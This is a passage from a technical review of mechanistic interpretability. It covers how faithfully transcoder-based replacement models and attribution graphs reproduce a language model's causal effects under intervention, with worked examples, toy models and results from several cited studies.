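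| Original model, with a feature's direction edited | The original's own sublayers | The choice of vector, and anything the researchers freeze |

Editing the original model gives the most direct evidence, since its own MLPs produce the response. The measured effect is the original's response to the vector used in the edit, which may differ from the effect of the concept in the feature's label. If a feature writes only 60% of what the original writes for "Michael Jordan", subtracting the feature's contribution leaves the other 40% in place.

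CLT features are harder to edit because each one writes to several layers. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, and that in the original model, the layer-3 MLP writes its unit in response to the one from layer 2. If a researcher adds both units while the original model runs, the layer-3 MLP responds to the layer-2 unit and adds another, making the total 3 units instead of 2.

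Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with what they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and compute in advance what the MLP outputs there would be with the feature changed. They then hold the outputs at those values, which prevents knock-on effects within the range, and let the original MLPs respond only after it. Their alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features in the range after each change, which captures the knock-on effects but reintroduces the surrogates' errors.

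Some of these experiments are also nearly certain to confirm the graph. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C. With attention frozen, the direct link from A to B is a fixed linear path, so changing A's contribution changes B almost automatically. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is whether C and the output then change as the graph predicts. That depends on how the original model's MLPs respond to the change in B, which the graph can represent incorrectly.

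### The exact condition for agreement

Causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one, gives a precise condition for two models to agree under intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, state it using two translations. The map τ turns a state of the detailed model M into a state of the simpler model M*, and the map ω turns interventions on M into interventions on M*. The models agree if

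τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

for every intervention I in a chosen family. Here M_I is the model M with the intervention I in place, and Solve gives the values of all the variables once the model has run. In other words, a researcher can intervene on M and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run M*, and must get the same answer both ways.

A local replacement model is guaranteed to meet this condition only on its own prompt with no intervention.

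The condition would be too easy to meet if τ could be any function. In the example with ReLU(a), τ could turn the original's state at (1, 0), where the output is 0, into the surrogate's state, where the output is 1. Constructive abstraction rules this out by requiring each variable in M* to have a separate group of variables in M and to depend only on that group. The surrogate's output must then be a function of the original's output alone. No such function exists for ReLU(a), which outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0), while the original outputs 0 at both. The other two surrogates pass this test, with translations that add 0.5 or multiply by 0.6.

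The translation τ is more constrained in a replacement model, because the surrogate's output feeds into later sublayers taken from the original, and these need the actual value rather than a rescaled one. So τ should leave the output unchanged, and e(x) must then be zero on every input that the interventions can produce. This is a stricter condition than getting the effects right, which only requires the error to stay constant.

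Variables are harder to match because features overlap in the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory of causal abstraction to handle this by allowing a change of coordinates, such as a rotation, before the matching. Ameisen and colleagues describe their replacement models as similar in spirit to causal abstraction, but note that its methods usually start from a specified task, while their surrogates learn from unlabelled data.

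A trained surrogate can't be expected to match the original exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded measure of agreement. Researchers choose a distance between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. One example compares the last digit of the sum of two whole numbers with the sum of their last digits. The two results differ by 10 when the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and are equal otherwise. The average distance is therefore 4.5, but the maximum is 10. A replacement model's faithfulness score depends on the same choices, and the average distance can be low even if the model is badly wrong on a group of interventions.

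### Choosing replacements for their behaviour under intervention

Researchers could also use agreement under intervention to decide which parts of a network to replace. *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification* (Asiaee, 2026) develops a method for doing this in simple feedforward networks. The method keeps some units and replaces the others with constants or with linear combinations of the kept units plus an offset. It aims for low interventional risk, which is the average distance between the outcomes of the original network and its replacement over a set of inputs and interventions.

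Minimising this risk directly would take too many runs, so the method ranks units by a score that is easier to compute. In the best-performing version, a unit's score is the variance of its activation multiplied by the squared length of its outgoing weights. This equals the average squared error in the logits when the unit's mean replaces its activation. The method therefore selects units by a replacement error, though one measured at the output, and uses interventions only afterwards to test the reduced network.

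The check uses interchange interventions, a form of patching in which some units take the values they would have on another input. Asiaee applied it to a small network that classifies handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in its last hidden layer. The reduced network still classified about 98% of the digits correctly, but under intervention it chose the same digit as the original only 78.2% of the time. Choosing units by variance alone gave 77.6%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

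The new score's advantage over variance was much clearer after Asiaee rescaled the units. Multiplying a unit's activation by some factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor changes the unit's variance but not the network's function. When Asiaee did this with random factors between 0.01 and 100, selection by variance kept a different set of units, and agreement fell to 59.2%, not far above the 55.4% for units chosen at random. Selection by the new score kept the same units as before, with the same agreement.

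Despite the 78.2%, the reduced network gets effects on the logits exactly right when the replacements are constants. The interventions change only kept units, and the removed units are in the same layer, so their values don't change in either network. The logits of the two networks therefore differ by the same amount before and after the intervention, as they would with f + 0.5. The predictions disagree because this fixed offset sometimes changes which digit scores highest.

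When a combination of kept units replaces a removed unit, intervening on the kept units also changes the replacement, although they have no such influence on the removed unit in the original network. As with ReLU(a), the replacement uses a correlation in the data as if it were a cause. With 64 units kept, this replacement raised agreement on the chosen digit by about 5 percentage points, but it also raised the KL divergence by 1.18. The false influence may partly explain the increase in KL divergence.

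All of these experiments use small networks and replace units only in the last hidden layer, so there are no further layers where a distortion could grow. Asiaee leaves attention and replacements across several layers to future work. For transcoders, penalising the difference between J_f and J_g during training would be a more direct approach.

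## How far apart are the effects when both models are perturbed?

Training doesn't reward surrogates for having the right slope, so researchers have to check afterwards how a replacement model responds to interventions. The most direct check is to perturb the original and the replacement in the same way and compare what changes. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their 18-layer model.

### Perturbing the original and the copy

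The copy in these experiments is the local replacement model, so both models have identical activations before any perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the original's attention patterns. They then perturb both models at a single token position and let the later MLPs in the original and the later surrogates in the copy respond. The surrogates can switch on features that were off before.

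They used three kinds of perturbation, which differ in how closely they resemble changes that occur in ordinary runs.

| Perturbation | What changes | How typical it is |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction | They add a feature's read direction to the residual stream | Unusual: the surrogates are most sensitive to these directions |
| Random direction | They add a random vector to the residual stream | Unusual: it may point where the model has little activity |
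| Upstream feature | They alter an earlier feature and therefore what it writes | Probably the closest to an ordinary run |

At each later layer, they subtract each model's clean activations from its perturbed ones to get a net change for the original and another for the copy. They compare the two changes by cosine similarity and normalised squared error. The cosine similarity of about 0.8 and error of about 0.4 quoted earlier were measured one layer after the perturbation. In the appendix, the cosine similarity at that layer is between 0.6 and 0.8 for the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

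Some geometry helps with reading these two numbers together. Let c be the cosine similarity and r the length of the copy's change divided by the length of the original's. If the squared error is measured relative to the original's change, then

error = 1 + r² − 2rc

With c = 0.8, an error of 0.4 means that r is either 1 or 0.6. So the copy's change is typically about as long as the original's, or somewhat shorter, and points about 37 degrees away from it. (Both figures are averages, so this is only approximate.)

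The formula also shows that a copy can get the direction roughly right and still have a large error. If c stays at 0.8 but the copy's change becomes twice as long as the original's, the error rises to 1.8, compared with 1 for a copy that didn't change at all. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar pattern over many layers, where the directions get gradually worse while the effect on magnitudes can be "catastrophically detrimental". They suspect that frozen normalisation causes the wrong magnitudes.

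The directions of the effects were about equally accurate for every size of CLT, with signs of getting slightly worse as the number of features grew, and the magnitudes were less accurate for larger CLTs. Yet larger CLTs had smaller replacement errors, and their replacement models matched the original's top token more often. Choosing among these CLTs by replacement error or output gap would therefore favor the ones whose effects were, if anything, less accurate.

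Even the result one layer on is hard to judge without a baseline, because the residual connection carries the perturbation forward in both models. Suppose the perturbation has length 1, and the original's MLP responds with a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to it. A copy whose surrogates didn't respond would still have a cosine similarity of 0.89 and an error of 0.2, both better than the reported averages. Real MLPs may respond much more strongly, so this example doesn't show that the surrogates are no better than unresponsive ones. But it would be useful to test a copy with unresponsive surrogates on the same perturbations.

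Ameisen and colleagues also ran the comparison with per-layer transcoders. Because the squared error depends on the size of the perturbation, they scaled each perturbation at layer 5 so that it changed layer 6 by a fixed proportion. The cosine similarities were broadly the same as for CLTs. The squared error one layer after the perturbation was lower for per-layer transcoders, but with the largest ones it grew slightly faster over the following layers than it did for CLTs. They suggest that CLTs may benefit from shorter paths through the copy, with fewer steps at which errors can build up. On this evidence, the choice between the two designs matters less for causal effects than for graph scores, where CLTs scored clearly higher.

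Another way to compare two models internally is to swap some of their layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to reproduce R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model. With about 10 features active per token, the copy's top token differed from the original's on 9.2% of tokens. The study also replaced various subsets of the original's layers with the copy's and measured the KL divergence. When training omitted one loss term, the "bridging loss", the error in the hidden states stayed low but the KL divergence after these partial swaps rose substantially. The original's layers were evidently sensitive to differences that barely affected the average error. However, swapping layers tests whether the two models' internal states are interchangeable, not whether the models respond alike when someone alters a feature.

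### Holding part of the network still

The paired experiments test the replacement model as a whole. People who use attribution graphs mostly want to know about particular features, so Ameisen and colleagues also ablated individual features and measured the effects in the original model. They used constrained patching, which avoids counting a CLT feature's effect twice.

Suppose a researcher wants to remove a feature that reads at layer 1 of a six-layer model and writes to all six layers, and chooses layers 1 to 3 as the patching range. The table shows what determines each MLP's output under this method and the alternative, iterative patching.

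| Layer | Constrained patching | Iterative patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recorded output, minus what the feature writes there | The same |
| 2 | The recorded output, minus what the feature writes there | Also includes changes in features that respond to the edit at layer 1 |
| 3 | The recorded output, minus what the feature writes there | Also includes changes in features that respond to the edits at layers 1 and 2 |
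| 4 to 6 | The original MLP, run on the altered stream | The same |

Constrained patching misses any change that removing the feature would have caused in the output of the original MLP at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues still prefer constrained patching for checking graphs because the intervention is more precise.

No range measures a feature's whole effect while letting the whole network respond to it. If the range ends at layer 3, the experiment doesn't directly remove what the feature writes to layers 4 to 6. If it ends at layer 6, every MLP output is fixed in advance, so the experiment can't measure how the original's MLPs respond.

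### How well graphs predict ablations

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They first tested whether a feature's influence score, which adds up all its paths to the output, predicts how much ablating it changes the original model's predictions. They measured the change by KL divergence, tried several patching ranges, and correlated the logarithm of the score with the logarithm of the change. Influence was the best predictor, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output, and both did better than the feature's activation. The indirect paths in a graph therefore contain some information about the original, since including them improves the prediction.

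In the other test, Ameisen and colleagues took pairs of features and compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with the proportional change in the later feature's activation after they ablated the earlier one. They always patched a range of three layers, starting where the ablated feature reads. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.72 over the 20 prompts. In their published scatter plots, few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a large effect and little influence.

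This is good evidence that graphs can help find the features that matter, but it is compatible with the poor long-range results. A ranking doesn't change if every effect is ten times too large, so the correlation can't detect the errors in magnitude that were the worst problem in the paired experiments. It also ignores signs, because influence scores have none and the researchers took the absolute value of each effect. If one feature excites another in the graph but inhibits it in the original model, the pair can still count towards a high correlation.

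Some of the agreement is also built in, because freezing attention makes direct effects nearly certain to match. The 0.72 correlation covers these direct effects as well as effects that pass through several of the original's MLPs. A separate correlation for pairs with no direct edge would be a much better test of the mechanisms the graphs describe.

### Choosing the layers and the strength

In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues tried different patching ranges for each group of features they suppressed and reported the one that reduced the correct logit the most. They did not use the same range everywhere because constrained patching stops features within the range from reacting. In the acronym prompt that ends in "DAG", for example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond, such as "say _A" and "say DA_". The researchers therefore expected the effect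 of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before the range reached layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended further.

Researchers can therefore use a graph to predict which range should work best. If they chose that range before running the intervention, the size of the effect would be a fairer test. Picking the largest effect afterwards shows that the features can matter at some setting, but it tends to overstate how much they matter at a typical one.

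Ameisen and colleagues also had to choose how strongly to intervene, and they call their choices ad hoc. The standard setting in these case studies replaces each activation a with −a, which changes it twice as much as an ablation does. This was often too weak. Suppressing "say _A" at this strength (−1) had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, and a noticeable effect appeared at −5, where the change is six times that of an ablation. They attribute this to "say _A" being a single feature, whereas the "say D_" group has six, and to its indirect influence on the output. When they added features that hadn't been active on a prompt, they often used activations well above the features' usual range.

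Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the paired results seem at odds with their case studies, and elsewhere describe the validation in those studies as very coarse. They usually perturbed a whole group of features at once, checked whether other features and the output moved in the expected direction, and used the layers with the largest effect. These choices help explain why the case studies worked so well, since a replacement model can pass such tests even if it would poorly predict how one feature, at one layer, affects a distant feature. Ideally, they would like to predict that effect for any pair of features.

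The sum 36 + 59 shows the difference between a directional prediction and an exact one. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, as if the final digits were 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. Both interventions changed the final digit and left the tens digit alone, which supports the separate paths shown in the graph for the two digits. But the explanation for the 98 doesn't predict the 91, and the researchers warn readers not to take it too seriously.

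Still, the case studies measure effects in the original model, which is an advantage over any score computed inside the surrogate. In one of them, replacing a "Texas" feature with a "California" one made the original model answer "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that measuring the effect in the original keeps the test partly independent of the surrogate, since a surrogate that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. That is right, although the test is less independent if researchers can increase the intervention's strength until something happens. Reporting the effect at every strength and range they tried would make the result much easier to assess.

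### How much frozen attention leaves out

All of these tests kept attention patterns fixed in the original model, so they could not measure any effect that works by changing those patterns. On the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing attention prevents Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from changing.

It is less clear how much frozen attention matters on average. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), activation patching of whole internal states kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so only about a tenth of the effect depended on changes in attention on the tasks tested. But when the intervention was along a direction that an optimiser had learned, much of the effect outside the intended route came from the attention weights at the position where the model gives its answer.

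The study's explanation is that a small attention weight α becomes large only when the head's score rises by about log(1/α). A weight of 0.01, for example, rises to about a half when the score increases by about 4.6. An ordinary swap between prompts may not change the score that much, but an intervention designed to have a large effect can. Steering a feature to −5 times its value, or far above its usual range, may be more like the designed intervention than the swap. If so, freezing attention leaves out more when researchers steer harder.

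### A stress test on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights and surrogates are private. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried one of the best-known results on open models. In the original experiment, Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with a line ending in "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the planned rhyme and added one for "green". This changed the ending only when they intervened at the newline before the second line, which suggests that the model had picked its rhyme before writing the line. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for another word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

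Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, using six open CLTs and four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. For each combination, he tried eight perturbation strengths at every token position in the prompt. The experiment tests whether CLT features have the effects we would expect from the Haiku result, but it isn't a paired test because he perturbed only the original models.

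As in Haiku, the intervention worked at only one position. But that position was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the second-to-last in the seventh, right next to where the model produces the rhyme. Intervening at the newline had no effect in any combination. The injected word reached a probability of 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. It stayed below 0.01 in the other five combinations, and below 0.00001 in four of those.

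Random CLT features also tended to have their largest effect at the last token, so the location alone tells us little about rhyming. But their effects were far smaller than those of the rhyme features. No random feature gave the token it most promotes a probability above 0.000004 in Gemma or 0.003 in Llama. The two successful interventions therefore depended on the particular features. They don't show planning, however, because they are also compatible with a model that chooses its rhyme at the last moment.

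In a further test, Jacopin steered at the newline and had the models write the whole line, as in the Haiku experiment. The injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end was unaffected. He then left out the transcoders and replaced the entire residual stream at the newline, at every layer, with that of a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. At least in these models, the surrogates alone are unlikely to explain the missing effect.

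He describes the gap as a boundary condition rather than a failed replication of the Haiku result. The models he studied are two to three orders of magnitude smaller, and their CLTs have far fewer features. He also had no attribution graphs for these CLTs, so he searched for features that write rhyming words, which can miss features that represent a plan in some other way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* did find rhyme planning in Qwen3 models, and differences in model size may explain the disagreement.

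The most useful result for anyone measuring effects in an original model may be how much those effects depend on the surrogate. With the same model (Qwen3-0.6B) and the same rhyme, the highest probability was about 0.009 with one CLT and 0.0000015 with another. The choice of feature also matters. In one combination, changing the injected feature raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25, and Jacopin points out that the Haiku study doesn't report the strength it used. A weak response in the original model may therefore only mean that the surrogate supplied a poor vector.

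### When a gradient takes the place of the intervention

Intervening on each component separately takes a lot of compute in a large model, so many circuit studies use attribution patching, which estimates the effects with only a gradient. Attribution patching doesn't involve a trained surrogate, but it raises the same question of how far the estimated effects differ from the model's actual effects.

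Let M(a) be a score such as the log-probability of the right answer, written as a function of one component's activation a. If an intervention changes a by δ, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The left side is the true effect, which activation patching measures. Attribution patching keeps only ∇M · δ, the gradient at the starting point multiplied by the change. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. For the function x², raising x from 3 to 4 adds 7. The gradient at 3 is 6, so attribution patching estimates 6, and the second-order term adds the missing 1.

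*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares these estimates with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Most of the results are for attention heads. The table gives a selection. Error is averaged in absolute terms over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. The corrected versions add the second-order term, either once or in five smaller steps.

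| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4 | 0.6 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

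In the indirect-object task, the model has to work out which of two people receives something, and in the greater-than task it has to give a larger number than the one in the prompt. The correction usually removes much of the error on these tasks, except in Pythia-410M, where the change δ is so large that a single correction overshoots. The correction helps much less on factual recall, where the error was between 42 and 69% in the five models tested and still between 32 and 64% after even the five-step correction. This poor result for gradients is discouraging because circuit studies often use factual-recall prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

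The error arises in a way that resembles the compounding in the paired experiments. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and little from the curvature of the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750%.

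These errors can change which components a study reports. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 11 in layer 4 by a factor of 4.4, so the head ranks 27th even though its true effect is the seventh largest. The second-order correction moves it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. The score is 1/6 in the x² example and 1.32 for head 11. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But the rule flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

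Normalisation is an obvious possible cause here too. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small to work without normalisation and comparing it with a similarly fine-tuned version that kept normalisation. Attribution patching was no more accurate without normalisation. Frozen denominators may still distort magnitudes in local replacement models, since the two methods make different approximations, but the result is a reason to test this directly, for example by repeating the paired experiments with the original's denominators frozen as well.

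Gradients are also more reliable for some models than for others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between the two was 0.09 and not statistically significant. For changes to the direction in an instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative. For the other changes, it was reasonably accurate in early layers but increasingly underestimated the effects in later ones.

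*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching, an attempt to improve the gradients that uses the term "replacement model" in another sense. Here, the replacement model computes exactly the same outputs as the original on every input and differs only in how it calculates gradients, so it has no replacement error or output gap, even after an intervention. Its estimates can still be wrong because they come from the altered gradients, not from running the intervention.

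The errors of attribution patching at least appear to be regular. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Minxing Zheng report that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is consistent across prompts for the same task. They therefore run the exact intervention on a few well-chosen components and use the errors measured there and on earlier prompts to adjust the estimates for the other components.

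## Can a surrogate match the activations and still compute them differently?

Comparing causal effects shows how much a surrogate differs from the original, but not what the surrogate computes instead. To find that out, researchers need an original whose computation they already know. Two research teams have built very small ones, and in both cases ordinary training produced a surrogate that computed its outputs differently. In real models nobody knows the full computation, but researchers can compare a surrogate's features with the MLP's own neurons.

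In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) explains why this problem is more serious for transcoders than for SAEs. A bad choice of SAE features makes a network harder to understand, but still describes its activations correctly. A transcoder replaces a computation, and there are usually several ways to compute the same thing, just as there are many algorithms for sorting a list. The problem is limited because transcoders have to match the network after every MLP. Two sorting programs with the same contents in memory after every step would probably be the same program. Even so, a transcoder can match the output of a single MLP and compute it differently.

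### A feature for one data point

The original in Olah's example takes a vector x and returns the absolute value of each entry:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output depends on one input, through two neurons. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the original's neurons almost exactly.

Olah then replaced a fraction of the training inputs with one fixed point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The original does nothing special with p. But when p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature for it, which adds

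p · ReLU(γ(p·x) − b)

to the output, where γ and b are constants. Suppose γ = 1 and b = 2 (these values are invented). On the input p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and writes p, which is the right answer. If only one or two of the first three entries are non-zero, p·x is at most 2 and the feature stays off. The transcoder also kept features for the three separate entries, but rotated them so that they no longer activated on p.

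The surrogate's output on p is correct, but it depends on the inputs in the wrong way. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the original's outputs change from (1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 1, 1). In the surrogate, the feature's activation falls to 0.9, so it writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph for this prompt would wrongly show x₁ as a cause of y₂ and y₃.

The transcoder learns such a feature only if the point p is repeated in its training data and the training rewards sparse activations. Without the special feature, p needs three active features, and with it only one. If p makes up a fraction q of the data and each active feature adds λ to the loss, the special feature lowers the average loss by 2λq per input. This fits Olah's finding, from varying both q and λ, that their product determines whether these features form.

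To detect them, Olah used a rough score. If a feature writes w when the input is p, its memorisation score is

ReLU(w·p/‖p‖ − max(w₁, w₂, w₃))

A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. One that writes only (1, 0, 0) scores 0, because 1/√3 is less than 1.

In a language model, a feature like this could be accurate. Models very likely memorise some of the text they see often, and a faithful transcoder should then have features for it. But the same feature can appear whether or not the original model has memorised anything, and reconstruction error on the repeated text is low in both cases.

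### Penalising the wrong slope

The outputs on p are correct, so the mistake shows up only in how they change with the input. On the first three entries, the original's Jacobian at p is the identity matrix, while the invented feature's Jacobian is all ones. Such differences in slope distort the effects of small interventions, as explained in the first-order argument about causal effects.

Olah therefore added a penalty for them to the training loss, called Jacobian matching:

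‖J_f − J_g‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. It equals 6 in the example because each of the six wrong entries contributes 1.

Computing the penalty directly would be very expensive. In Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian of one MLP has 2,560 × 2,560 entries, about 6.6 million, and it's different for every token. But the penalty is also equal to an average over random vectors v:

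K · E‖J_f v − J_g v‖²

where K is a constant that depends on how v is scaled. Backpropagation can compute these products cheaply without ever writing out the matrices. If the entries of v are independently +1 or −1, then K = 1. In the example, the difference J_g v − J_f v is (v₂ + v₃, v₁ + v₃, v₁ + v₂). Its squared length is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so the average is 6, as it should be. One random vector per training example gives a noisy estimate, and the noise averages out over training.

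With this penalty, the feature for p disappeared. The features for the three separate entries were still slightly rotated, so the repair wasn't perfect.

A transcoder might also satisfy the Jacobian penalty without computing the right thing. It could learn features with large weights and very negative offsets, which are barely active but have steep slopes. These features would correct the Jacobian while adding little to a penalty on total activation. The tanh penalty makes this harder because it comes closer to counting active features, however weak they are. Olah suggests that researchers could also penalise each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which depends only on the lengths of its read and write vectors and whether it is active.

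Olah doesn't think a transcoder should match the original's Jacobian exactly. Suppose the original spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When that feature is active, the Jacobian should have one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the other things. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds along each of a set of perpendicular input directions.) The nine small ones are side effects of superposition, which a transcoder is supposed to remove, so it shouldn't reproduce them. This leaves open how close the match should be, and in a real model it's hard to tell which small singular values are side effects.

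The note reports no test on a language model, and Olah asks readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. But it does show that training can produce a surrogate with small errors but the wrong slopes.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can go wrong in another way, because its features can write the output of later MLPs directly. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrate this with a model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. They set the weights by hand, so they know exactly how the model works. It has two MLPs and no attention. The first MLP computes

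e₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), e₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)

e₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), e₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

out = ReLU(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ − 1)

Exactly one of e₁ and e₂ is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 if a and b are equal. The same goes for c and d, so the final output is 1 only when both XORs are true.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer, reconstructed both MLPs perfectly but never used a feature at the second layer. Eight features at the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding outputs.

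Per-layer transcoders can't take this shortcut, because a first-layer feature can't write to the second MLP's output. In the same experiment, their second-layer features read the intermediate values, as the original model does.

Because of the shortcut, the CLT can give the wrong effect for an intervention. Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, so that e₁, e₃ and the final output are all 1. Deleting e₁ from the residual stream between the two layers changes the original's output to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, an effect of −1. In the CLT, the effect is 0 because the first-layer features have already fixed the final output at 1. The CLT has no replacement error on any of the 16 inputs, so no error node would reveal this difference.

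### Why sparsity rewards the shortcut

The CLT's loss penalizes active features but adds very little penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. TopK limits only how many features are active, so additional write vectors add no penalty.

The tanh penalty does depend on the length of a feature's write vectors, but it concatenates them before measuring. A feature with N write vectors of length 1 therefore has a total length of √N, while N separate features with one such vector each have a combined length of N. For two layers, with the activation and the constant in the penalty both set to 1, the penalty is tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89 for the single feature and 2 tanh(1) ≈ 1.52 for the two separate features. If both solutions reconstruct the outputs equally well, training favours the single feature, which skips the step.

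A large lookup table need not incur a large penalty, because the penalty depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many there are. To compute an AND of ten XORs, a model like the one above needs 21 neurons, while a table needs 1,024 features for the true cases alone, but at most one of those features is active on any input. The largest CLTs have tens of millions of features, which leaves room for many tables. But real models handle far more varied inputs than this one, and Lange and colleagues accept that tables may be infeasible there, which would force a CLT to represent intermediate steps.

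### Signs of skipped steps in language models

The evidence from real models is less direct. The researchers trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small under matched conditions. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with a CLT, nearly all of the positive contribution to the model's top prediction came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the layers contributed about equally.

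We would expect both results if CLTs fold later steps into early features. But a CLT is supposed to represent a repeated feature once, at the layer where it first appears, so even a perfectly faithful CLT would have more features in early layers. The two sets of surrogates for Gemma also came from different developers, so the graphs may differ for other reasons.

For example, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. In the graph from the per-layer transcoders, two groups of features produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The CLT's graph also has features for "sell", but it connects them mostly to features in the first two layers, many of which just identify tokens. A reader would conclude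 from the per-layer graph that the prediction depends largely on general grammar, but from the CLT's graph that the model has memorised the text.

To test the verb features, Lange and colleagues suppressed them moderately, and the prediction changed from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and they were active in none of 20 control prompts. This is fairly good evidence that the features reflect something general that the CLT's graph leaves out. It doesn't settle how the model recalls the licence, and the researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right about that while the per-layer transcoders show intermediate structure that the model doesn't have.

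### When is it right to merge steps?

Shorter graphs are also one of the main reasons for using CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues compare graphs by measuring how much of the tokens' influence on the output travels along paths of each length. In the capital-city graphs mentioned earlier, the average path length was 2.3 edges with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, so readers have fewer links to interpret and fewer near-duplicate features to merge by hand.

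Longer chains are also more likely to break, because the trace stops at any feature the surrogate hasn't learned. If each feature has a 90% chance of having been learned, a seven-feature chain like the one for Copenhagen is complete only about 48% of the time. Merging the seven features into one makes a break much less likely.

Whether a merge is acceptable therefore depends on whether the merged steps were doing the same thing. Lange and colleagues distinguish repetition, in which several layers reinforce the same direction, from a multi-step circuit, in which a later layer reads one feature and writes another. They propose cutting the link between the layers in the original model to tell which is present. The behaviour should survive the cut if the layers only repeat each other. If the later layer depends on what the earlier one wrote, the behaviour should fail, as it does in the Boolean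 model. By this standard, merging the Copenhagen features with each other may be harmless, but merging away the step where they activate a Denmark feature is not. Average path length falls in both cases, so it can't measure quality without such a test.

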